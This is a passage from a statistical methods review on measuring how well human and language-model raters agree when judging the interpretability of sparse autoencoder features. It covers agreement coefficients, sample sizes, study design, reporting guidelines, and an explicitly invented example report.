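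A model can also agree closely with human raters and still be unable to distinguish similar SAEs. The paper's new SAE design scored an average of 0.924, and the standard design it builds on scored 0.921. Random scoring errors would mostly cancel out over many latents, but a slight tendency to favor one style of explanation could easily produce a gap of 0.003. Jin and colleagues write in one place that their design does not significantly affect interpretability and in another that it enhances it, but these scores support only the first statement.

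### Testing whether a model can replace a rater

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure for deciding whether a model agrees with people enough to be used in place of a person. It needs at least three people who have judged some of the same items. The researcher leaves out each person in turn and checks, item by item, whether the model or that person better matches the remaining people.

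Let *h* be the share of items on which the person does better than the model, and *m* the share on which the model does better. The remaining items are ties. The model beats that person in the test if

*h* − *m* < *ε*

by a statistically significant margin. The allowance *ε* reflects the fact that a model is cheaper and faster than a person, so it may be worth using even if it is slightly worse. The proposed values are 0.2 if the people are experts, 0.15 if they are trained annotators and 0.1 if they are crowdworkers. The model passes overall if it wins against at least half of the people.

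For example, suppose a person does better on 14 of 100 items, the model does better on 10, and they tie on 76. The person's advantage is 0.04, with a standard error of about 0.05. The model wins with an allowance of 0.15 (*p* = 0.01, before correcting for multiple comparisons) but not with an allowance of 0.1 (*p* = 0.11).

Lasy and colleagues had only two people per example, too few for this test. Jin and colleagues had three, and GPT-5-mini would probably pass even in the worst case. When annotator 1 is left out, that person can do better than the model only where the model differs from annotator 2 or 3. The model differs from them on at most 26 of the 450 predictions, or 5.8%, which is significantly below the strictest allowance of 10% if the predictions are independent. The figures for the other two annotators are slightly lower. Predictions about the same latent are probably not fully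 independent, so the evidence is weaker than this calculation suggests.

Passing the test shows that the model can replace a person without greatly changing the answers. The answers may still be wrong, because a model that makes the same mistakes as people will also do well on the test.

### What happens when the examples change

The human comparisons above each used one set of examples. Van der Ben and colleagues tested how much automated scores change when researchers make different choices about the examples, models and wording. They used SAEs trained on Pythia-160M and on Apertus-8B, a larger Swiss model, with about 250 features in most experiments. In separate experiments, they varied:

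- the text collection, using four collections that included Wikipedia and computer code;
- the draw, taking five random samples of ten passages from each feature's 100 strongest examples;
- the explainer, using Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini;
- the wording, using three paraphrases of each explanation;
- the SAE architecture, using three designs.

Besides the three usual scores, they measured purity, which is high if the strongest activations occur in passages that fit the explanation. This table shows the intraclass correlations, with Pythia before Apertus:

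| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Redrawing the examples gave ICCs between −0.08 and 0.35, all poor. Changing the text collection had a similar effect. Some of that variation may be legitimate, since a feature can behave differently in code and in encyclopedia articles, but scores also changed a lot between two general collections of web text, which is harder to explain that way.

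For one Pythia feature, three of the five draws produced exactly the same explanation, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". Its simulation scores in those draws were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. The explanation can't have caused the difference, so van der Ben and colleagues attribute it to the passages used for scoring. Researchers would not have noticed the problem by checking whether the explanations stayed similar.

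The SAE architecture accounted for at most 2% of the variance in scores on Pythia. On Apertus, it accounted for 15% for detection and at most 3% for the other scores. Pipeline choices accounted for nearly all of the rest. The largest source of variance was the draw for simulation and purity (47% to 63%) and the text collection for detection (60% on Pythia and 46% on Apertus). The average simulation score on Pythia ranged from 0.60 to 0.76 across the three architectures, but from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws.

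This is a good reason to distrust comparisons between papers that used different pipelines. It does not show that architecture never matters, because the comparison sets four pipeline choices against architecture alone, and the three SAE designs may have been about equally interpretable.

### Why the scores may be less unstable elsewhere

Some of the instability may be specific to this experiment. The average simulation scores in the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 for Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 for Apertus. If each feature's examples had been sampled separately, the mean over so many features should hardly have changed between draws, and the two models, which have different features, should not have shown nearly the same pattern. Perhaps one random seed picked the same positions from every feature's list of 100 examples, and the order or strength of those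 examples affected the scorer. Such a common shift would not explain why the highest-ranked features changed.

Detection provides cleaner evidence because its average stayed between 0.60 and 0.63 in every draw, yet its ICCs were still only 0.18 and 0.07. The features' detection scores varied little, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. As in the study by Jin and colleagues, the score did not rank features reliably because they differed so little.

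The reliability of fuzzing also depends heavily on the setup, and the method can be fairly reliable in one pipeline but nearly useless in another. When van der Ben and colleagues changed only the wording of explanations, fuzzing had an ICC of about 0.25. A score that unreliable could not be expected to correlate above 0.50 with human ratings, yet Paulo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69. Paulo and colleagues used 200 passages per feature in their comparison of scoring methods, while van der Ben and colleagues used far fewer and got fuzzing scores close to chance.

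### What this means for studies with human raters

Only language models gave scores in this experiment, so human ratings may be more stable. But human studies usually show every rater the same draw of examples, which could be misleading. When Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini read the same ten examples of each Apertus feature, the detection scores of their explanations had an ICC of 0.85. When one explainer read different draws, the ICC was 0.07. Comparing only the two explainers would have suggested that detection measured a stable property of the features.

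The same thing can happen with people. Let *F* be the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between features, *D* the variance that comes from which examples the researchers happened to draw, and *E* the variance from raters and other noise. If all raters see the same draw, *D* looks like a difference between features, and the agreement is

(*F* + *D*)/(*F* + *D* + *E*).

If every rater sees a separate draw, it is

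*F*/(*F* + *D* + *E*).

With *F* = 40, *D* = 30 and *E* = 30, agreement is 0.70 for a shared draw but 0.40 for separate draws. Only the lower figure reflects how stable the ranking would be with new examples.

Showing raters more examples should help, but it might look like a mistake in a study where all raters see the same randomly drawn examples. If each rater saw three times as many, *D* would fall to about 10. Agreement would rise from 0.40 to 0.50 with separate draws but fall from 0.70 to 0.63 with a shared draw. A researcher who chose the number of examples by maximizing agreement on one fixed dashboard could therefore show people too few.

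## How much agreement is enough, and how to report it

Researchers usually compare a kappa or an intraclass correlation with a published scale. The best known is from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). On this scale, agreement is slight for a kappa of up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80, and almost perfect above that.

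Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example. In that example, two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, sorted patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. They agreed on 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients, giving kappas of 0.21 and 0.30, both "fair" on the scale. But the Winnipeg neurologist was certain of the diagnosis for 84 of the 149 Winnipeg patients, while the New Orleans neurologist was certain for only 44. That difference would matter a great deal if treatment depended on the diagnosis.

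Klaus Krippendorff proposed stricter limits for content analysis, in which people sort texts into categories. He suggested relying on variables with reliability above 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.80. He later called even 0.80 "a pretty low standard". For intraclass correlations, many researchers follow *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016), which rates values below 0.5 as poor, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 as good, and above 0.9 as excellent.

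These three coefficients are often close for yes-or-no ratings. Yet a value of 0.65 is "substantial" on the first scale, too low for even tentative conclusions on the second, and "moderate" on the third.

### Why no cut-off fits every use

Krippendorff's limit of 0.80 was meant for studies that correlate two hand-coded variables. According to Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, he had observed that such correlations tend to be insignificant when reliability is lower. By Spearman's formula for noisy measurements, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.24 if both variables had a reliability of 0.80, and as 0.20 if both had 0.667. A correlation of 0.20 would be significant with 100 texts but not with 50, so even for this purpose the right cut-off depends on the sample size.

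Reidsma and Carletta also showed that the kind of disagreement can matter more than the amount. They simulated 3,000 items with five possible labels, added the mistakes of an imaginary human coder, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items. Random mistakes had little effect on the network, even at low kappas, but when the coder overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. The labels used for testing had the same bias, so the network looked more accurate than it was. This false accuracy could appear even with a kappa above 0.8 if the true pattern in the data was weak.

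The same problem could affect the study by Kim and colleagues, which used a classifier to extend each expert's judgments to a whole SAE. If an expert's labels were strict, the classifier's labels would be too, and testing it on more of that expert's labels would not reveal the bias. Reidsma and Carletta recommend looking for patterns in the items on which raters disagree. For features, a simple start is to count how often each rater was the one who said "interpretable" in a disagreement.

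Cut-offs also don't account for how precise an estimate is. Gwet argues in *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients* that a coefficient of 0.50 may be acceptable in a study with 25 items, three raters and four categories, but is not significantly different from zero with 10 items, two raters and two categories. In his simulations, agreement between purely random ratings could qualify as "excellent".

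Gwet's remedy is to calculate how likely the true coefficient is to fall in each range, then use the highest label whose lower bound it has more than a 95% chance of reaching. The skewed sample in the earlier example had a kappa of 0.33 with a standard error of 0.15, which is "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale. But the true value has only about an 81% chance of being above 0.20, so Gwet's rule gives "slight". The balanced sample, with a kappa of 0.76 and a standard error of 0.065, is still "substantial".

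Koo and Li likewise apply their scale to the 95% interval instead of the estimate. They also advise using at least 30 items and three raters, according to *Quantitative photogrammetric methodology for measuring mammalian belly score in the painted dog*, which applied their scale to measurements of ten photographs. Even with 30 features and three raters, the interval for an ICC of 0.75 runs from about 0.60 to 0.86, which covers much of both "moderate" and "good".

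### What different uses need

As *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* notes, what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the assessment. A simple model shows how much the requirements differ. Suppose half the features are interpretable, and raters are equally accurate about both kinds and make independent mistakes. Each kappa then corresponds to a particular accuracy:

| Kappa | Chance that a rater is right about a feature | Features needed per SAE to detect a 10-point difference | Chance that five accepted features are all interpretable |
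|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 100% | 390 | 100% |
| 0.80 | 95% | 490 | 76% |
| 0.50 | 85% | 780 | 45% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 1,570 | 24% |

The third column assumes one rating per feature and an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between two SAEs. Halving kappa doubles the number of features needed, so a study that compares averages can make up for noisy raters with a larger sample. A kappa of 0.5 would be acceptable in such a study. But a larger sample does not help if raters favor one of the SAEs, for instance because they know which one their colleagues designed.

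The last column applies to work that uses individual features. At a kappa of 0.5, if someone builds a circuit from five features that a single rater has accepted, the chance that all five are interpretable is below 50%. To improve those odds, the five features need more raters or further tests, because rating additional features would not help.

Choosing the best features from a ranking also requires high agreement. Suppose two people score 100 features and each picks the ten with the highest scores. If the scores are roughly normally distributed and have an ICC of 0.5, the two lists will share about three features. With an ICC of 0.8, which Koo and Li would call good, they will share five or six. So even with good reliability, a researcher who plans to edit a model using the top ten features can expect a second rater to replace almost half of them.

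A safety claim that rests on one feature needs the most evidence. If a company wants to monitor a model with a feature labeled "deception", a high kappa across 200 other features is little evidence that this label is right. Several people should interpret that feature. If each has an 85% chance of being right and they err independently, the majority of five will be wrong only 2.7% of the time. But if there is also a 5% chance that the dashboard misleads everyone, the risk of a wrong label rises to about 7.5%, and adding raters who read the same dashboard cannot bring it below 5%.

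Reducing that risk requires new inputs and experiments on the model. For example, if the feature fires on all 300 new examples of deception, its true miss rate on examples of that kind is probably below 1%. Agreement between raters is still useful because a label that people interpret differently does not give a clear prediction to test.

### Averaging several raters

The formula used earlier for averaged ratings is called the Spearman–Brown formula, after Charles Spearman and William Brown, who worked it out separately in 1910. Averaging *k* raters leaves the variance between features, *F*, unchanged but divides one rater's noise, *E*, by *k*. Since one rater's reliability is *R* = *F*/(*F* + *E*), the reliability of the average is

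*R*ₖ = *F*/(*F* + *E*/*k*) = *kR*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*R*).

If *F* and *E* are both 50, one rater has a reliability of 0.50. Two raters have 50/75, or 0.67, three have 0.75 and five have 0.83. The table adds two other starting points:

| One rater | Average of two | Average of three | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

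The second rater improves reliability more than any later one. Raising reliability from 0.50 to 0.90 would take nine raters, so improving the rubric may be cheaper than recruiting more people.

A paper should make clear whether its reliability figure describes one rater or the average of several. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)*, which asked people to judge recordings of emotional speech, reports an ICC of 0.751 for a single rater and 0.99 for the average. Both are correct, but only the first shows how far to trust one person's answer. The paper also credits Koo and Li with a different scale, on which "excellent" starts at 0.75 instead of 0.90, so a label like "excellent" without the number could mislead readers about both the type of ICC and the cutoff.

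The formula holds only if averaging reduces all the noise, which it doesn't when every rater sees the same examples. In the earlier illustration, the variance was 40 from real differences between features, 30 from the draw of examples, and 30 from raters. Raters who share one draw have an apparent reliability of 0.70, and the formula predicts 0.92 for the average of five. But averaging reduces only the raters' part, from 30 to 6, so real differences account for 40/76 of the variance, or 0.53. If each of the five raters saw a separate draw, averaging would also reduce the examples' part to 6, and the share would be 40/52, or 0.77.

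### How many features to rate

The approximate standard error of kappa can be turned around to find how many features a study needs. For a 95% interval that extends a distance *w* to either side of kappa,

*n* = (1.96/*w*)² × *Pₒ*(1 − *Pₒ*)/(1 − *Pₑ*)².

Suppose two raters in a pilot agree on 85% of features and chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.70. For a 95% confidence interval of ±0.1 around kappa, researchers need 19.6² × 0.1275/0.25, or about 196 features.

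If nearly all the features are interpretable, as in the skewed sample, observed agreement is 0.88 and chance agreement is 0.82. The same formula then gives 19.6² × 0.1056/0.0324, or about 1,250 features. The fuller formula by Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt gives about 850, still more than four times as many as in the balanced case. Researchers who cannot rate that many could include more features from the rare category in the sample or give up on a precise kappa.

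Medical studies are often smaller than this. *A descriptive study of samples sizes used in agreement studies* found a median of 119 items for categorical judgments, and only a third of the papers justified their sample size. With 119 features, the interval would be about ±0.13 in the balanced case and about ±0.3 in the skewed one.

### A study design in order

Researchers have to plan the analysis before collecting data, because some data cannot show how well raters agree, however many ratings there are. *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)* (Gerke, Möller and colleagues, 2018) describes a student in Denmark who asked statisticians for help after collecting the data. Two raters had examined tissue from diseased arteries, and a third had read scans of the same places. The study covered 2,625 tissue stains, but they came from only five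 vessels in three patients. Because only the third rater used the scans, any difference from the other two could have come from the rater or the method. As far as Gerke and colleagues know, the student never reported the agreement analyses.

A feature study would have the same weakness if people judged thousands of passages from only thirty latents, or if one person rated all the neurons and another all the latents. Once researchers have settled what they want to compare and which coefficient they will use, they can proceed as follows:

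1. Draw the features at random from a stated population, or divide the population into groups and state how many come from each. Oster, Carney and colleagues (2013), in *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology*, did this for the B-Path study. They sampled at random within 20 groups defined by age, breast density and original diagnosis, took extra cases of atypia and DCIS, and planned to adjust for the true frequencies in the analysis. Feature researchers could form groups by how often a latent is active or by its automated score.

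2. Write the rubric and pilot it on features that will not appear in the main study. The rubric should define "interpretable" in a way that raters can check, for instance by requiring one description to fit at least 16 of 20 examples. It should also say what "Maybe" means. The pilot supplies the agreement figures for the sample-size calculation.

3. Have every rater judge a random shared subset, and mix these features with the rest so that nobody takes more care over them. The other features can have one rater each.

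4. Hide where each feature came from and any machine-written label, and show the features in random order. If the study compares latents with neurons, both need the same dashboard layout.

5. Vary the examples. For half of the shared features, all raters can see the same passages, and for the other half each rater can see a separate draw.

6. Repeat some features after several weeks. Gerke and colleagues note that the smallest full design for studying both kinds of reliability has two raters who each judge every item twice. Repeating a random part of the sample is cheaper and still helps distinguish raters who change their own minds from raters who apply different standards.

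7. Record every rater's first answer before anyone discusses it. Oster and colleagues also had their experts note how confident they were, whether a case was borderline, and whether they would want a second opinion. The group can then settle disagreements for the final labels, but it should calculate agreement from the first answers.

### Which reporting guidelines carry over

Medical researchers already have a guideline for reporting such studies. Jan Kottner and colleagues published the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies, or GRRAS, in 2011. The *GRRAS checklist for reporting of studies of reliability and agreement* (2021) has 15 items, and all of them apply to features with small changes:

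| GRRAS items | What a feature study should report |
|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | That it measures agreement between or within raters, and what earlier studies found |
| 2 | The dashboard and the rubric, including the exact question |
| 3 and 7 | The model, layer and SAE, any excluded latents, and how the study sampled the rest |
| 4 and 12 | Whom the raters represent, their training and experience, and the characteristics of the sampled features |
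| 6 and 11 | The planned and actual numbers of raters, features and repeats, and the reason for the sample size |
| 8 and 9 | What raters could see, the time between repeats, and whether they worked independently |
| 10 and 13 | The statistical method, with estimates of reliability and agreement and their uncertainty |
| 14 and 15 | What the results mean in practice, and the individual ratings |

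Several of the feature studies in the earlier sections omit basic details, such as the number of raters. Item 13 of GRRAS asks for both reliability and agreement, which people often confuse. GRRAS defines reliability as how well a measurement tells items apart, and agreement as the degree to which scores are identical. A feature study should therefore report both a coefficient such as kappa and the raw agreement.

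Oster and colleagues found two gaps when they applied GRRAS to B-Path. They wanted researchers to describe the source of the cases and, if they measured accuracy, to explain how they set the reference diagnosis. For a neural network feature, the source includes the text collection, and the reference could be the network's activations on new inputs or the result of an intervention.

A revised guideline called GRRAS-COSMIN is under way. Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues (2026), in *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, say one reason for the revision is that people still confuse reliability with agreement. Their preparatory review will exclude data on the reliability of automated systems, so the new guideline may offer little help to researchers who use language models as raters.

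For automated scores, van der Ben and colleagues propose a Minimum Reporting Checklist with five fields: the name, size and subject matter of the text collection; the number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them; the number of independent draws; the name and version of the model that wrote the explanations; and at least one measure of stability.

The first three fields apply unchanged to human studies, and they fill the largest gap in GRRAS, which has no item on drawing new examples of the same feature. The selection rule can also change which features a study covers. When van der Ben and colleagues required exactly ten activating examples, they excluded 51% of the Apertus features. In a human study, the fourth field would describe whoever wrote the label, and the fifth would include agreement between raters who saw separate draws of examples. Automated studies should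 also report the model that scores the explanations, which the checklist omits even though van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge that the scorer can affect the results.

Van der Ben and colleagues also propose a Stability Check, in which researchers repeat the evaluation with new draws. The scores pass if their ICC is at least 0.5 and the overlap between the top features in different draws is at least twice that expected by chance. They measure overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one list.

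These thresholds are reasonable minimums for comparing papers, which is the purpose of the check, but they are too low for choosing individual features. Under the same assumptions as before, if two draws with an ICC of 0.5 each ranked 100 features, their top tens would have about three features in common. That is more than three times the overlap expected by chance, so the scores would pass, but about seven of the ten features would differ between the draws.

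### The cost of a second rater

When the number of ratings is limited and a study needs only an average, rating new features makes that average more precise than rating the same features twice. Suppose a study can collect 600 ratings, raters accept about 60% of features, and kappa is 0.7. The standard error of the average is 2.0 percentage points with one rating for each of 600 features, and 2.6 points with two ratings for each of 300 features.

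*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found much the same trade-off in an earlier version of their study of image classifiers. For most budgets, two workers per image gave the best results, or one if the SigLIP model supplied the starting probabilities. They estimated that better sampling and pooling cut the cost of their main study from $108,000 to $720.

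However, their design relied on a rater error rate of 13%, estimated from five neurons with clear concepts such as lizards. In the 2026 version, the estimate was 23%, and the main study cost three times as much. Measuring rater error on a few easy features can therefore make a cheap design look safer than it is.

Having a second person rate only a subset of the features avoids most of the extra work. At three minutes per feature, one person takes 50 hours to rate 1,000 features. Having a second person rate a random 200 of them adds 10 hours, and 200 features are enough to estimate kappa to within about ±0.1 if the verdicts are fairly balanced.

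Having more than one person rate only a subset of features is not enough when individual features matter, because most of them still get a single reading. But researchers usually select only a few features for editing or monitoring. Two more people could each read a shortlist of 20 in an hour, so the time required is a weak reason to skip a second opinion on them.

### A model report

The following paragraphs and table show how a study could report its results. The study and all its numbers are invented.

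> Three machine learning researchers, each with at least a year's experience of SAEs, independently judged whether latents from an SAE on layer 12 of a language model are interpretable, meaning that one description fits at least 16 of 20 activating passages. The study used a random 600 of the 14,900 latents (out of 16,384) that were active in at least 60 passages from a 10-million-token sample of the Pile. For each latent, raters saw 20 passages from the full range of activation and no machine-written labels. All three judged 200 of the latents and divided the other 400 among themselves. A pilot with 30 other latents, in which raters agreed 85% of the time, suggested that 200 shared latents would give an interval of about ±0.1 for kappa. The raters saw the same passages for a random half of the shared latents and separate random draws for the rest. They accepted 62%, 60% and 56% of the shared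 latents. Across all 600, the estimated share of interpretable latents is 59% (95% interval 55% to 63%, which covers the sampling of latents but not of raters). Fleiss' kappa was 0.76 when raters saw the same passages and 0.63 when they saw separate ones, a difference that could be due to chance (95% interval −0.02 to 0.29). Four weeks later, each rater judged 40 latents again and on average repeated 90% of the verdicts. The raters then discussed the 44 latents on which they had disagreed, but the table shows their original answers. This agreement is high enough to compare the SAE's average with that of another SAE if the same people rate both, but too low to discard a latent because one person rejected it. All individual ratings are available online.

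| | Same passages (100 latents) | Separate passages (100 latents) |
|---|---|---|
| All three raters accepted | 51 | 45 |
| Two of three accepted | 9 | 15 |
| One of three accepted | 8 | 12 |
| None accepted | 32 | 28 |
| Average agreement between two raters | 89% | 82% |
| Fleiss' kappa (95% interval) | 0.76 (0.66 to 0.87) | 0.63 (0.51 to 0.75) |
| When one rater accepts, another agrees | 91% | 85% |
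| When one rater rejects, another agrees | 86% | 78% |
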